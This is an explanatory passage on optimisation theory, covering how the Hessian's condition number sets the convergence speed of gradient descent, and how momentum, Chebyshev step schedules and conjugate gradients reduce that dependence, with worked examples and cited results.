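# Why the conditioning of the Hessian sets the speed of gradient descent

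## The loss, its gradient and its Hessian

Gradient descent looks for a minimum of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Augustin-Louis Cauchy introduced it in 1847, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) calls it the simplest and most widely used method of optimisation. Almost every neural network trains by some variant of it. At each step, the method multiplies the slope in every direction by the same number, the learning rate. This works well when the function curves about equally in all directions. When some directions curve sharply and others hardly at all, the sharp ones require a small learning rate, so gradient descent needs many steps to make progress along the flat ones. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, largely determines how long gradient descent takes.

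### The loss and the downhill step

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by doing arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list and n for its length. Training starts from N examples, each an input x paired with the right answer t. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how far the network's output f(θ, x) falls from t, and the training loss is the average over the examples:

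L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), tᵢ)

The examples stay fixed during training, so L depends only on θ. With two parameters, L can be pictured as a landscape, where θ is the position on the map and L(θ) is the height. The algebra is the same with a billion parameters. The optimiser is meant only to reduce L quickly. The ultimate goal is good performance on inputs outside the training set, which a low training loss does not guarantee.

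The gradient g = ∇L(θ) is the list of the n partial derivatives of L. Its jth entry is the rate at which the loss changes when parameter j moves and the others stay put. For a small move v, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀv

Among all moves v of one fixed short length, gᵀv is most negative when v points exactly opposite to g. That is why −g is the direction of steepest descent, and it leads to the update rule of gradient descent:

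θ ← θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. The length of each step is η times the length of g, so the steps shrink where the loss flattens out, even if η is fixed. The argument covers only very small moves around the current point. It gives no reason to think that the minimum lies in the direction −g, and often the minimum lies in a different direction.

The learning rate η determines whether gradient descent converges and how quickly. In the lecture slides *Gradient Descent*, Tibshirani minimises f(x₁, x₂) = ½(10x₁² + x₂²) with three fixed learning rates. The iterates diverge within 8 steps when η is too large, have still not converged after 100 when it is too small, and converge in about 40 when it is well chosen. Line search instead looks for the best η at every step, but Buchanan and colleagues consider this one-dimensional search too difficult to solve at each iteration for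 deep networks. Computing g over the whole training set also takes too much computation, so people estimate it from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), and good line-search methods for such noisy estimates are lacking. Until this report discusses noise, g means the exact gradient.

### How backpropagation supplies the gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradient g exactly, up to machine precision, with one forward run and one backward sweep. Estimating g by nudging each parameter in turn and measuring the change in loss takes n + 1 runs, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) points out. The estimate is also inexact whatever the size of the nudge, because a large nudge adds approximation error and a small one adds rounding error.

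Backpropagation works because any program that computes a loss is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, whose derivatives are known. The forward run computes the intermediate values and stores them. The backward sweep then computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each intermediate value v, starting from the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is . For every earlier value v, it applies the chain rule: it takes each value u that the program computed directly from v, multiplies the derivative already found for u by ∂u/∂v, and adds up the products.

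*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at the point (2, 5). The forward sweep gives 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product and −0.959 for the sine, so y = 11.652. The backward sweep starts with the derivatives of y with respect to these three terms, which are 1, 1 and −1. Since x₁ enters the logarithm and the product, its derivative is 1/2 + 5 = 5.5. Since x₂ enters the product and the sine, its derivative is 2 − cos 5, about 1.72. One backward sweep gives both derivatives, and one would still be enough for a million inputs.

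Computing the gradient by backpropagation takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the function itself. Baydin and colleagues put the multiple below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5. More importantly, the multiple does not grow with n, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls by its usual name, the cheap gradient principle. Baydin and colleagues also timed both methods on a formula from thermodynamics. With 50 variables, backpropagation took 1.96 times as long as the formula itself, and the nudging method took 28.6 times as long. With 8 variables, the figures were 2.16 and 6.93. Backpropagation does use extra memory, because the program has to store the forward values until the backward sweep reaches them.

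### Curvature in every direction

The gradient is the slope at one point. To know how far that slope can be trusted, one needs to know how fast it changes, and that is curvature. For a function of one variable the second derivative measures it. For n variables there is a second derivative for every pair of parameters, and together they fill an n × n matrix, the Hessian H, with entries

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

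The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. It supplies the next term of the Taylor approximation:

L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀv + ½vᵀHv

If v has length 1, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. The loss curves upwards along v if this value is positive and downwards if it is negative.

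Gradient descent never computes H, but it implicitly assumes a value for it. Tibshirani shows this by replacing H in the formula above with 1/η times the identity matrix and choosing the v that minimizes the approximation. Setting the derivative g + v/η to zero gives v = −ηg, the gradient descent step. This step is exactly right for a loss whose curvature is 1/η in every direction. If the true curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, no single η matches both.

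Because H is a symmetric n × n matrix, the spectral theorem guarantees that it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, qₙ. Multiplying qᵢ by H only scales it by a number, the eigenvalue λᵢ, so Hqᵢ = λᵢqᵢ. Since qᵢ has length 1, the curvature along it is qᵢᵀHqᵢ = λᵢ. The largest and smallest eigenvalues are the largest and smallest curvatures in any direction. A mode is an eigenvector together with its curvature.

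Suppose now that θ is near a minimum, and write its displacement from the minimum as c₁q₁ + … + cₙqₙ. The gradient vanishes at the minimum itself, and the second-order approximation becomes

L(θ) − L_min ≈ ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λₙcₙ²)

The loss is a sum of n separate parabolas, one along each eigenvector qᵢ of the Hessian. The gradient's component along qᵢ is λᵢcᵢ, the curvature times the distance from the minimum.

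Gradient descent takes the same path whether we describe it in the network's own parameters or along these tilted axes, so we can choose the axes that make the algebra easiest. In *A Toy Model*, from his course notes at the University of Toronto, Grosse suggests drawing the contours of a two-variable function on a sheet of paper, with arrows pointing downhill, and then turning the sheet. The arrows turn with it. If we rotate the function and the starting point together, the whole path of gradient descent rotates with them.

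When all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss surface near the minimum is a bowl. In two dimensions its contours, the lines of equal loss, are ellipses around the minimum with their axes along the eigenvectors. From the formula above, the contour at height h over the minimum reaches a distance √(2h/λᵢ) along qᵢ, so the ellipse is longer in directions of smaller curvature. If the curvatures are equal, the ellipses are circles. If they are very unequal, the bowl is a long, narrow valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. The direction of steepest descent is always at right angles to the contours, so it points straight to the minimum when the contours are circles, but from the side of a narrow valley it points across to the opposite wall.

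Not every point of a loss landscape sits in such a bowl. According to Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, the Hessian of a network during training typically has some large positive eigenvalues, some small positive ones, some small negative ones and many zeros. A point where the gradient is zero and the eigenvalues have both signs is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The standard theory starts with the bowl, which is the simpler case.

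### The condition number

For a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive, the condition number is

κ = λmax / λmin

The condition number κ is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only for a round bowl. A problem with κ near 1 is well-conditioned, and one with κ far above 1 is ill-conditioned. Because κ is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies every eigenvalue by 1,000 and leaves κ unchanged. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* adds that dividing the learning rate by 1,000 then gives the same path.

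The function f(x, y) = ½(x² + 100y²) has second derivatives of 1 along x and 100 along y, and its mixed derivative is zero, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and 100 and κ = 100. The contours are ten times as long as they are wide. At the point (1, 1), the gradient (x, 100y) is (1, 100), so steepest descent points within about half a degree of the y axis, even though the minimum at the origin lies along the diagonal. A step with η = 0.01 lands on (0.99, 0). The loss drops from 50.5 to 0.49, but x covers only one hundredth of its distance to the minimum. From there steepest descent points straight at the minimum, but the gradient is small, so the next step moves x by less than 0.01.

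Rotating this bowl by 45 degrees gives f(x, y) = ½(50.5x² − 99xy + 50.5y²). The eigenvalues are the same, so κ is still 100. The second derivatives with respect to x and y are both 50.5, and the uneven curvature comes entirely from the xy term. Anyone who checked the parameters one at a time would therefore think the problem was perfectly conditioned.

Numerical analysts also use the term "condition number" for how sensitive a problem's answer is to small errors in its data. *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) defines the condition number of a matrix A as ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, which is roughly the largest factor by which a relative error in A can grow when A is inverted. For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, this product in the Euclidean norm is exactly λmax/λmin, so the same number measures both how much errors can grow and how difficult descent is. According to *Who Invented the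 Matrix Condition Number?* (Higham, 2019), John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine were already using this ratio in 1947.

### Why training makes do with first derivatives

Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses gradients but no second derivatives. Tibshirani formally defines a first-order method as one where every point visited equals the starting point plus some combination of the gradients computed so far. Optimisation theorists also use the term first-order oracle for a procedure that returns only the loss and the gradient at any chosen θ.

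In these examples, each component of the gradient is a curvature multiplied by a distance, and one gradient alone cannot separate the two. The gradient of the narrow valley ½(x² + 100y²) at (1, 1) is (1, 100), and so is the gradient of the round bowl ½(x² + y²) at (1, 100). A gradient descent step with η = 1 reaches the minimum of the round bowl exactly, but in the narrow valley it takes y from 1 to −99.

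The Hessian would separate them, but it has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the gradient has a million entries and takes a few runs of the model to compute, while the Hessian has a trillion entries. Strang told his students at MIT that when there are too many variables for second derivatives, "we settle for first derivatives". But automatic differentiation can compute the product Hv, for a chosen direction v, without writing H down, using a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, so one such product is enough to find the curvature along v.

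## How the condition number sets the speed of gradient descent

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, so that the second-order Taylor formula holds everywhere and not just near the minimum, and suppose that all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive. The displacement from the minimum along the eigenvector qᵢ is cᵢ, and the gradient in that direction is λᵢcᵢ. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient:

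cᵢ ← cᵢ − ηλᵢcᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢ

After k steps, the displacement along qᵢ is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ times its starting value. This factor does not depend on the other modes, so gradient descent on n parameters amounts to n separate one-dimensional problems that share only the learning rate.

The loss above the minimum after k steps is

½ Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏcᵢ²

Steep modes count for more in this sum, and for most learning rates they also shrink faster. As Goh (2017) points out in *Why Momentum Really Works*, this is why the loss often drops sharply in the first few steps and then falls slowly once only the flat modes are left.

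### The stability limit

The product ηλ determines how a mode changes at each step. If ηλ is below 1, the displacement shrinks and keeps its sign, so θ moves down one side of the parabola. If ηλ is 1, a single step reaches the bottom. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots to the other side but ends up closer to the bottom than before. At 2, each step lands equally far away on the opposite side, so θ oscillates forever. Above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away than before.

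For gradient descent to converge from any starting point, every mode has to shrink, and the steepest one imposes the tightest limit:

η < 2/λmax

In the bowl from Tibshirani's slides, with curvatures 10 and 1, this limit is 0.2, and in the narrow valley ½(x² + 100y²) it is 0.02. With η = 0.021 in the valley, each step multiplies y by −1.1, so after 100 steps y is nearly 14,000 times its starting size. Meanwhile, x shrinks by only 2.1% per step, and would shrink much faster with a learning rate almost fifty times as large.

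### The best fixed learning rate

With a fixed η, the long-run convergence rate depends on the slowest mode, which is the one with the largest |1 − ηλ|. As a function of λ, |1 − ηλ| is V-shaped with its minimum at λ = 1/η, so its largest value between λmin and λmax is at one of the two ends. The eigenvalues in between affect only how the loss falls before the slowest mode dominates.

Gleich (2023), in *Condition Numbers and Convergence*, finds the best η by following the two ends as η grows from zero. At first both factors are positive and both shrink, with the flattest mode lagging behind. Once η passes 1/λmax, the steepest mode overshoots, and the size of its factor starts to grow again while the factor of the flattest mode keeps falling. The best η is the one at which the two are equal:

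ηλmax − 1 = 1 − ηλmin, so η = 2/(λmax + λmin)

A larger η slows the steepest mode, and a smaller one slows the flattest. Putting this η back into either factor gives the amount by which each step multiplies the error:

(λmax − λmin)/(λmax + λmin) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

The factor by which each step shrinks the distance to the minimum depends only on κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. At κ = 1 the factor is zero, and one step reaches the minimum. At κ = 100 it is 99/101, so each step removes about 2% of the remaining distance.

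The table shows how many steps it takes to cut the distance to the minimum a millionfold in the worst case.

| κ | Error factor per step at the best η | Steps at the best η | Steps at η = 1/λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 69 | 132 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 691 | 1,375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9980 | 6,908 | 13,809 |
| 10,000 | 0.99980 | 69,078 | 138,149 |

For large κ, the number of steps at the best η is close to (κ/2) ln(10⁶), or 6.9κ, so a condition number ten times as large means ten times as many steps. Each further factor of 10 in accuracy adds only about 1.15κ steps, however accurate the answer already is. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. The loss gap (the loss minus its minimum value) is proportional to the square of the distance, so cutting it a millionfold takes half as many steps as the table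 gives, or 346 at κ = 100. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) uses this dependence on κ to motivate its chapter on accelerated methods, such as momentum, which replaces κ with roughly √κ in the step count.

The last column of the table uses η = 1/λmax, which removes the steepest mode in one step and multiplies the flattest by 1 − 1/κ at each step. This takes roughly twice as many steps as the best η, but it does not require λmin, which is hard to estimate, and it stays safely below the stability limit. The best η is κ/(κ + 1) times that limit, which is 1% below it at κ = 100 and only 0.01% below it at κ = 10,000, so a slight underestimate of λmax makes gradient descent diverge.

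Overestimating λmax does much less harm. If the estimate is twice the true value, training takes about twice as many steps. For linear least squares, Chizat (2020), in *Optimization with gradient methods*, uses the average squared length of the input vectors in place of λmax. This number equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is never less than λmax, and it takes one pass over the data to compute.

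### Choosing the step length anew each time

Exact line search replaces the fixed η with one chosen at each step to reach the lowest point along −g. On a quadratic, this gives η = gᵀg/(gᵀHg), the reciprocal of the curvature along the gradient.

Take ½(x² + κy²) and start from (κ, 1). The gradient is (x, κy) = (κ, κ). Its two components are equal, because the greater distance along x exactly makes up for the smaller curvature. The curvature along this diagonal is (1 + κ)/2, so the best η is 2/(κ + 1), and the step lands on

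(κ − 1)/(κ + 1) · (κ, −1)

The first step lands at the mirror image of the starting point on the opposite wall of the valley, slightly closer to the minimum, and the next step crosses back in the same way. With κ = 100, the path runs from (100, 1) to (98.02, −0.98) to (96.08, 0.96), and it takes 691 steps to get a million times closer to the minimum. The line search gives η = 2/(κ + 1) at every step, which is the best fixed learning rate.

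The line search causes the zigzag. Each step ends at the lowest point along its line, where the slope in that direction is zero, so the next gradient is perpendicular to the step just taken. In two dimensions, the steps therefore alternate between two directions, and here both cross the valley at 45 degrees.

The starting point (κ, 1) is a worst case. From (1, 1), with the same κ of 100, exact line search reduces the distance to the minimum by a factor of a million in six steps. In two dimensions, the path returns to the line through its starting point and the minimum at every second step, so progress from a good starting point stays fast. With many parameters, such starting points are rare, and the worst-case factor usually predicts the speed fairly well.

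Line search optimizes only one step at a time, and choosing the learning rates for several steps together can do better. Two steps with learning rates η₁ and η₂ multiply a mode by (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ), so a small factor in one step can make up for a large one in the other. Suppose the eigenvalues lie anywhere between 1 and 100, and η alternates between 0.0117 and 0.0645. The larger value is more than three times the stability limit and makes the steepest mode grow 5.5-fold, but the smaller value first cuts that mode to 17% of its size. Each pair of steps multiplies every mode by at most about 0.93, compared with 0.96 for two steps at the best fixed rate, so the millionfold cut takes about 350 steps instead of 691.

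These two learning rates come from a Chebyshev polynomial. On quadratics, longer cycles of the same kind reduce the number of steps to the order of √κ (Jeong and Hong, 2026, *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*). The cancellation relies on the curvature being the same at both steps, which a general loss does not guarantee. Altschuler and Parrilo's silver schedule still helps when the curvature varies. It builds each schedule by joining two copies of a shorter one with a longer step between them, and it needs on the order of κ^0.786 steps. At κ = 10,000, κ^0.786 is about 1,400. Jeong and Hong proved that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it includes negative steps.

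### Losses that are not quadratic

The Hessian of most losses changes with θ, so optimisation theorists use two bounds that hold everywhere. The rest of this derivation follows their usual notation, with f for the function and L for the upper bound. The function f is L-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. It is μ-strongly convex if f(θ) − (μ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. If f is twice differentiable, the two conditions together mean that every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between μ and L at every θ. The condition number κ is then L/μ.

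On a quadratic, with the tightest possible bounds, L/μ equals λmax/λmin. On other functions, L/μ can be much larger than the condition number at any single point. For example, with only one parameter, the Hessian has one eigenvalue, so λmax/λmin is 1 everywhere. But if the curvature falls from 100 far from the minimum to 1 near it, L/μ is 100. A fixed η of 1/100 is then stable far from the minimum, but near it each step removes only 1% of the remaining distance.

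Chizat works out μ and L for logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty α‖θ‖² added to the loss. The penalty guarantees μ = 2α, and L is at most the average squared length of the inputs plus 2α. If that average is 100, κ is at most 101 when α = 0.5 and at most 11 when α = 5. People add such penalties so that the classifier does better on new data. Faster convergence is a side effect, although the penalty also moves the minimum.

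In the worst case, gradient descent converges no more slowly on such a function than on a quadratic. De Klerk, Glineur and Taylor (2016) proved in *On the worst-case complexity of the gradient method with exact line search* that, from any starting point, each step with η = 2/(L + μ) multiplies the loss gap by at most ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))², and that the same bound holds for exact line search. The zigzag from (κ, 1) meets this bound at every step, so the bound cannot be improved, and exact line search has no better worst case than this fixed η. They found the proof by solving numerically for the worst case, guessing the formulas behind the numbers and checking them by hand.

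If the function is convex but μ is zero, κ is infinite and this bound no longer guarantees any progress. Gradient descent with η = 1/L still reduces the loss gap, which after k steps is at most a constant times L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/k, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* a minimum. This second bound does not depend on κ. The sum above shows why for a quadratic, where each mode contributes ½λ(1 − ηλ)²ᵏc². A steep mode contributes little because (1 − ηλ)²ᵏ is small, and a very flat one contributes little because λ is small. So the loss can be low long before θ is near the minimum, even when κ is huge.

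### When the minima form a line or a surface

Strong convexity allows only one minimum, but many problems have a whole line or surface of them, such as fitting a linear model with more parameters than examples. For example, every point on the line x + y = 1 is a minimum of f(x, y) = ½(x + y − 1)². The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so λmax/λmin is infinite, yet gradient descent with η = ½ reaches the line in one step from anywhere. The zero eigenvalue doesn't slow it down because it belongs to the direction along the line, and gradient descent doesn't need to move in that direction to reach a minimum.

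A weaker condition handles this case. Boris Polyak used it in 1963 to prove linear convergence, and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in the same year. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality requires that, for some μ > 0 and every θ,

½‖g‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*)

where f* is the minimum value of f. In words, the gradient has to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. On a quadratic, ‖g‖² is the sum of λᵢ²cᵢ² and 2(f − f*) is the sum of λᵢcᵢ². Each term in the first sum is λᵢ times the matching term in the second, and modes with λᵢ = 0 drop out of both. The inequality therefore holds with μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue that is not zero. In the example above that is 2, the same as L, which fits with convergence in one step.

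Strongly convex functions satisfy the inequality with the same μ. Davenport (2021), in *Convergence of gradient descent*, derives this on a quadratic from the lower bound

f(θ + v) ≥ f(θ) + gᵀv + (μ/2)‖v‖²

The right-hand side is smallest at v = −g/μ, where it equals f(θ) − ‖g‖²/(2μ). So f* is at least this value, and rearranging gives the inequality.

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, prove linear convergence from it in a few lines. Because f is L-smooth, a parabola of curvature L bounds it from above:

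f(θ + v) ≤ f(θ) + gᵀv + (L/2)‖v‖²

A gradient descent step with η = 1/L means v = −g/L, which gives

f(θ − g/L) ≤ f(θ) − ‖g‖²/(2L)

So each step lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality makes this at least (μ/L)(f(θ) − f*). Subtracting f* from both sides leaves

f(θ − g/L) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(θ) − f*)

The loss gap shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − μ/L per step. The proof uses neither convexity nor a unique minimum.

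This simple bound is pessimistic. On a quadratic with η = 1/L, the loss gap in the flattest mode shrinks by (1 − μ/L)² per step, so convergence takes half as many steps as the bound gives. *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (Kassing and Kruse, 2026) attributes the difference to such proofs combining the largest and smallest curvatures as if both occurred in the same direction.

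For some functions the bound is looser still. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which has stretches of downward curvature but satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative never exceeds 8, so L = 8 and the guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/256 per step. At that rate, coming within 0.00001 of the minimum from x = 3 could take thousands of steps, but gradient descent with η = 1/8 does it in nine.

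Still, no first-order method can improve the dependence on L/μ for every function that satisfies the inequality. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) constructs functions on which any such method needs on the order of (L/μ) ln(1/ε) gradients to cut the loss gap to a fraction ε. Each gradient of these functions reveals only one new coordinate to move along, so a method has to work through them one at a time. Gradient descent is therefore optimal for this class up to a constant, and the gain from momentum depends on assumptions beyond the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality.

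The inequality implies that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Typical deep networks have other points with zero gradient, as Karimi and colleagues note, so the inequality does not hold across their whole loss landscape. It can still hold close to a minimum, and Kassing and Kruse assume that it does and that the loss is twice continuously differentiable there. The minima near that point then form a smooth surface, with zero curvature along it and curvature of at least μ at right angles to it. They proved that for any η below 2/L, gradient descent that gets close enough converges to one of these minima, and that its distance to that minimum eventually shrinks per step by a factor arbitrarily close to the larger of |1 − ημ| and |1 − ηL|, or faster. This is the rate for quadratics, and at the best η it is again (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), with κ = L/μ.

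The theorem applies only within a neighbourhood of the minimum, whose size it does not specify. It does not bound the number of steps a network needs to get there, or guarantee that training gets there at all. On the way, the Hessian can change a great deal and have negative eigenvalues, in which case λmax/λmin no longer measures how elongated the bowl is.

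## How momentum reduces the dependence on the condition number

At κ = 10,000, gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate can take 69,078 steps to cut the distance to the minimum a millionfold. On a quadratic, momentum brings this below a thousand, at least with exact gradients (noise reduces the gain). Each step still uses one gradient, and the only extra memory goes to a copy of the previous θ. The oldest version is Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method of 1964:

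θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηgₖ + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

The last term repeats a fraction β of the previous step, with β between 0 and 1. Each step is therefore −η times a weighted sum of the current and past gradients, where the gradient from k steps earlier has weight βᵏ. Along the floor of a narrow valley, successive gradients point the same way, so the steps grow to as much as 1/(1 − β) times their length without momentum. Across the valley, the gradients alternate in sign and mostly cancel.

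### The best settings on a quadratic

On a quadratic the modes separate, just as they do for gradient descent. The displacement c along one eigenvector follows

cₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)cₖ − βcₖ₋₁

where k counts the steps. Substituting cₖ = zᵏ gives a quadratic equation for z:

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0

Every solution combines powers of the two roots, so the root with the larger absolute value sets the long-run speed. The product of the roots is β. If they are complex, both have absolute value √β. If they are real and different, one of them is larger than √β in absolute value, and the mode shrinks more slowly. For a given β, then, no mode can do better than a factor of √β per step, and a mode achieves it when

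(1 − √β)² ≤ ηλ ≤ (1 + √β)²

The best β is the smallest one for which all the eigenvalues still fit into this range. That puts λmin at the lower end and λmax at the upper end. Dividing one condition by the other gives √κ = (1 + √β)/(1 − √β), and therefore

β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))² and η = 4/(√λmax + √λmin)²

In the long run, the error in every mode then shrinks by a factor of √β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step, which is the rate of gradient descent with √κ in place of κ. The square root comes from the lower end of the range, where the flattest mode gives √β = 1 − √(ηλmin). Gradient descent multiplies the error in that mode by 1 − ηλmin per step. If ηλmin is 1/10,000, momentum removes about 1% of that error per step instead of 0.01%.

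For eigenvalues between 1 and 10,000, the formulas give β = 0.961 and η = 0.00039, about twice the best η for gradient descent. The error factor is 99/101, the same as for gradient descent at κ = 100. Based on the rate alone, momentum needs 691 steps, compared with 69,078 for gradient descent on the same problem.

These settings leave no room for error in η, because the eigenvalues fill the whole permitted range. Raising √β from 0.980 to 0.985 makes the rate the same for every η between 0.000225 and 0.000394, but increases the step count by about a third. An article on momentum in ICLR Blogposts calls this range of settings the robust region.

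### The early transient

The figure of 691 accounts only for the powers of √β. At Polyak's settings, the flattest and steepest modes each have a repeated root, so their solutions have the form (a + bk)zᵏ. The factor a + bk grows with k, which delays convergence.

Suppose the method starts from rest, with θ₋₁ = θ₀. At κ = 10,000, the flattest mode after k steps is (1 + 0.0198k) × 0.9802ᵏ times its starting size, and the steepest is (1 + 1.98k) × 0.9802ᵏ times its starting size. The steepest mode grows almost 37-fold by about step 50, which raises its contribution to the loss about 1,350-fold. It takes 1,074 steps to fall to a millionth of its starting size.

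The first step causes most of this. Polyak's η is nearly twice the stability limit of gradient descent, and the steep modes remain stable only because the momentum term offsets each overshoot. The first step has no momentum term, so it is a plain gradient step that multiplies the steepest mode by −2.92. The ICLR article uses η/(1 + β) for the first step, about half of η. The factor is then almost exactly −1, no mode grows beyond its starting size, and the worst case takes 835 steps.

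### The limit for methods that combine past gradients

To find out whether a better combination of gradients can improve on 835, *Acceleration Methods* (d'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor, 2021) represents each method as a polynomial. On a quadratic, k steps of any method that combines past gradients linearly multiply the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ by P(λ), where P is a polynomial of degree at most k with P(0) = 1. For gradient descent, P(λ) = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. The best method for k steps corresponds to the polynomial of this kind that stays as close to zero as possible between λmin and λmax.

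Among polynomials of degree at most k that equal 1 at zero, a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial has the smallest maximum absolute value between λmin and λmax. That maximum is 2qᵏ/(1 + q²ᵏ), where q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). At κ = 10,000 it falls to one millionth at k = 726, and heavy-ball momentum with the shorter first step needs about 15% more iterations than that.

The Chebyshev method can be run as heavy-ball momentum with values of η and β that change from step to step, or as gradient descent without momentum, with the reciprocals of the polynomial's 726 roots as learning rates. David Young proposed the second version in 1953. Its longest step is nearly 5,000 times the stability limit and multiplies the steepest mode by about 9,900, so the other steps have to shrink that mode by far more. On a quadratic, the order of the steps doesn't affect the final point in exact arithmetic, but in practice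 it strongly affects rounding errors, as Liu and Ye (2026) point out in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*.

Yurii Nesterov's lower bound uses a single quadratic on which all these methods are slow. *Why Momentum Really Works* gives a version in which the parameters form a chain:

½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ₊₁)² + (2/(κ − 1))‖θ‖²

Here the subscripts number the parameters, not the steps. The first term pulls θ₁ towards 1, the sum pulls neighbours towards each other, and the last term pulls every parameter towards 0. The slope along θᵢ depends only on θᵢ and its neighbours. If we start from θ = 0, only the slope along θ₁ is nonzero, so the first step can change only θ₁. The second step can also change θ₂, and after k steps every parameter beyond the kth is still exactly 0.

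For a very long chain, the condition number approaches κ and the minimum is at θᵢ = qⁱ. With κ = 10,000 these values fall by 2% from one parameter to the next, so θ₆₉₁ is about one millionth at the minimum but still 0 after 690 steps. The largest error in any parameter therefore shrinks by at most a factor of q per step on average, which is the heavy-ball rate. Giving each parameter its own learning rate doesn't help, because any learning rate times a slope of zero is zero.

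The argument requires a chain longer than the number of steps. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) notes that Nesterov's own version of the bound holds only for the first n/2 iterations, where n is the number of parameters. Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin proved in 1979 that, within such limits, every deterministic method that uses only losses and gradients needs on the order of √κ ln(1/ε) steps in the worst case to reduce the error by a factor ε, even if it combines the gradients nonlinearly.

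### Conjugate gradients

The worst case assumes that the eigenvalues could lie anywhere between λmin and λmax. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published a method in 1952 that adapts to the eigenvalues actually present, without having to know any of them. Conjugate gradients moves along a direction d, which is −g at the first step. It uses exact line search along d, with η = gᵀg/(dᵀHd), and then chooses the next direction from the new gradient g′:

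d′ = −g′ + (‖g′‖²/‖g‖²)d

So it is heavy-ball momentum with η and β recomputed at every step, at the price of one Hessian-vector product.

On the bowl ½(x² + 100y²), gradient descent with exact line search zigzags for 691 steps from the starting point (100, 1). Conjugate gradient takes the same first step, to (98.02, −0.98), where the gradient is (98.02, −98.02). The squared length of this gradient is 0.961 times that of the previous one, so the method adds 0.961 times the previous direction, (−100, −100), to the negative gradient. The new direction is (−98.02, 98.02) + 0.961 × (−100, −100), or about (−194.1, 1.94), which points straight at the minimum, and the second step reaches it.

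This is no accident of two dimensions. On a quadratic, the kth point of conjugate gradients has the lowest loss of all the points that one can reach by adding combinations of the first k gradients to the starting point. In terms of polynomials, it does at least as well as any polynomial P of degree k with P(0) = 1. If the Hessian has m distinct eigenvalues, the polynomial

(1 − λ/λ₁)(1 − λ/λ₂)···(1 − λ/λₘ)

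has degree m and is zero at all of them, so conjugate gradients reaches the minimum in at most m steps. A quadratic with a million parameters whose eigenvalues are all either 1 or 10,000 takes two steps. Heavy-ball momentum at Polyak's settings can take over 800 on the same problem, because its fixed η and β depend only on the two extremes. If the eigenvalues form m tight clusters instead, m steps bring conjugate gradients close to the minimum.

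Rounding errors can delay convergence, and the guarantee depends on exact gradients and a constant Hessian.

### When the curvature changes

Heavy-ball momentum also relies on constant curvature, because the momentum term offsets an overshoot only if the slope on the next step is what a quadratic would give. In 2016 Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard found a function of one variable on which the method can fail to converge. Its minimum is at 0 and its curvature is 25 everywhere except between x = 1 and x = 2, where it is 1. This gives κ = 25, for which Polyak's settings are η = 1/9 and β = 4/9. With these settings, the method can end up repeating the points 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12 forever. Because of the stretch of low curvature, the slope at 2.12 is only 29, compared with 53 for the quadratic 12.5x², so the step back from there is too short.

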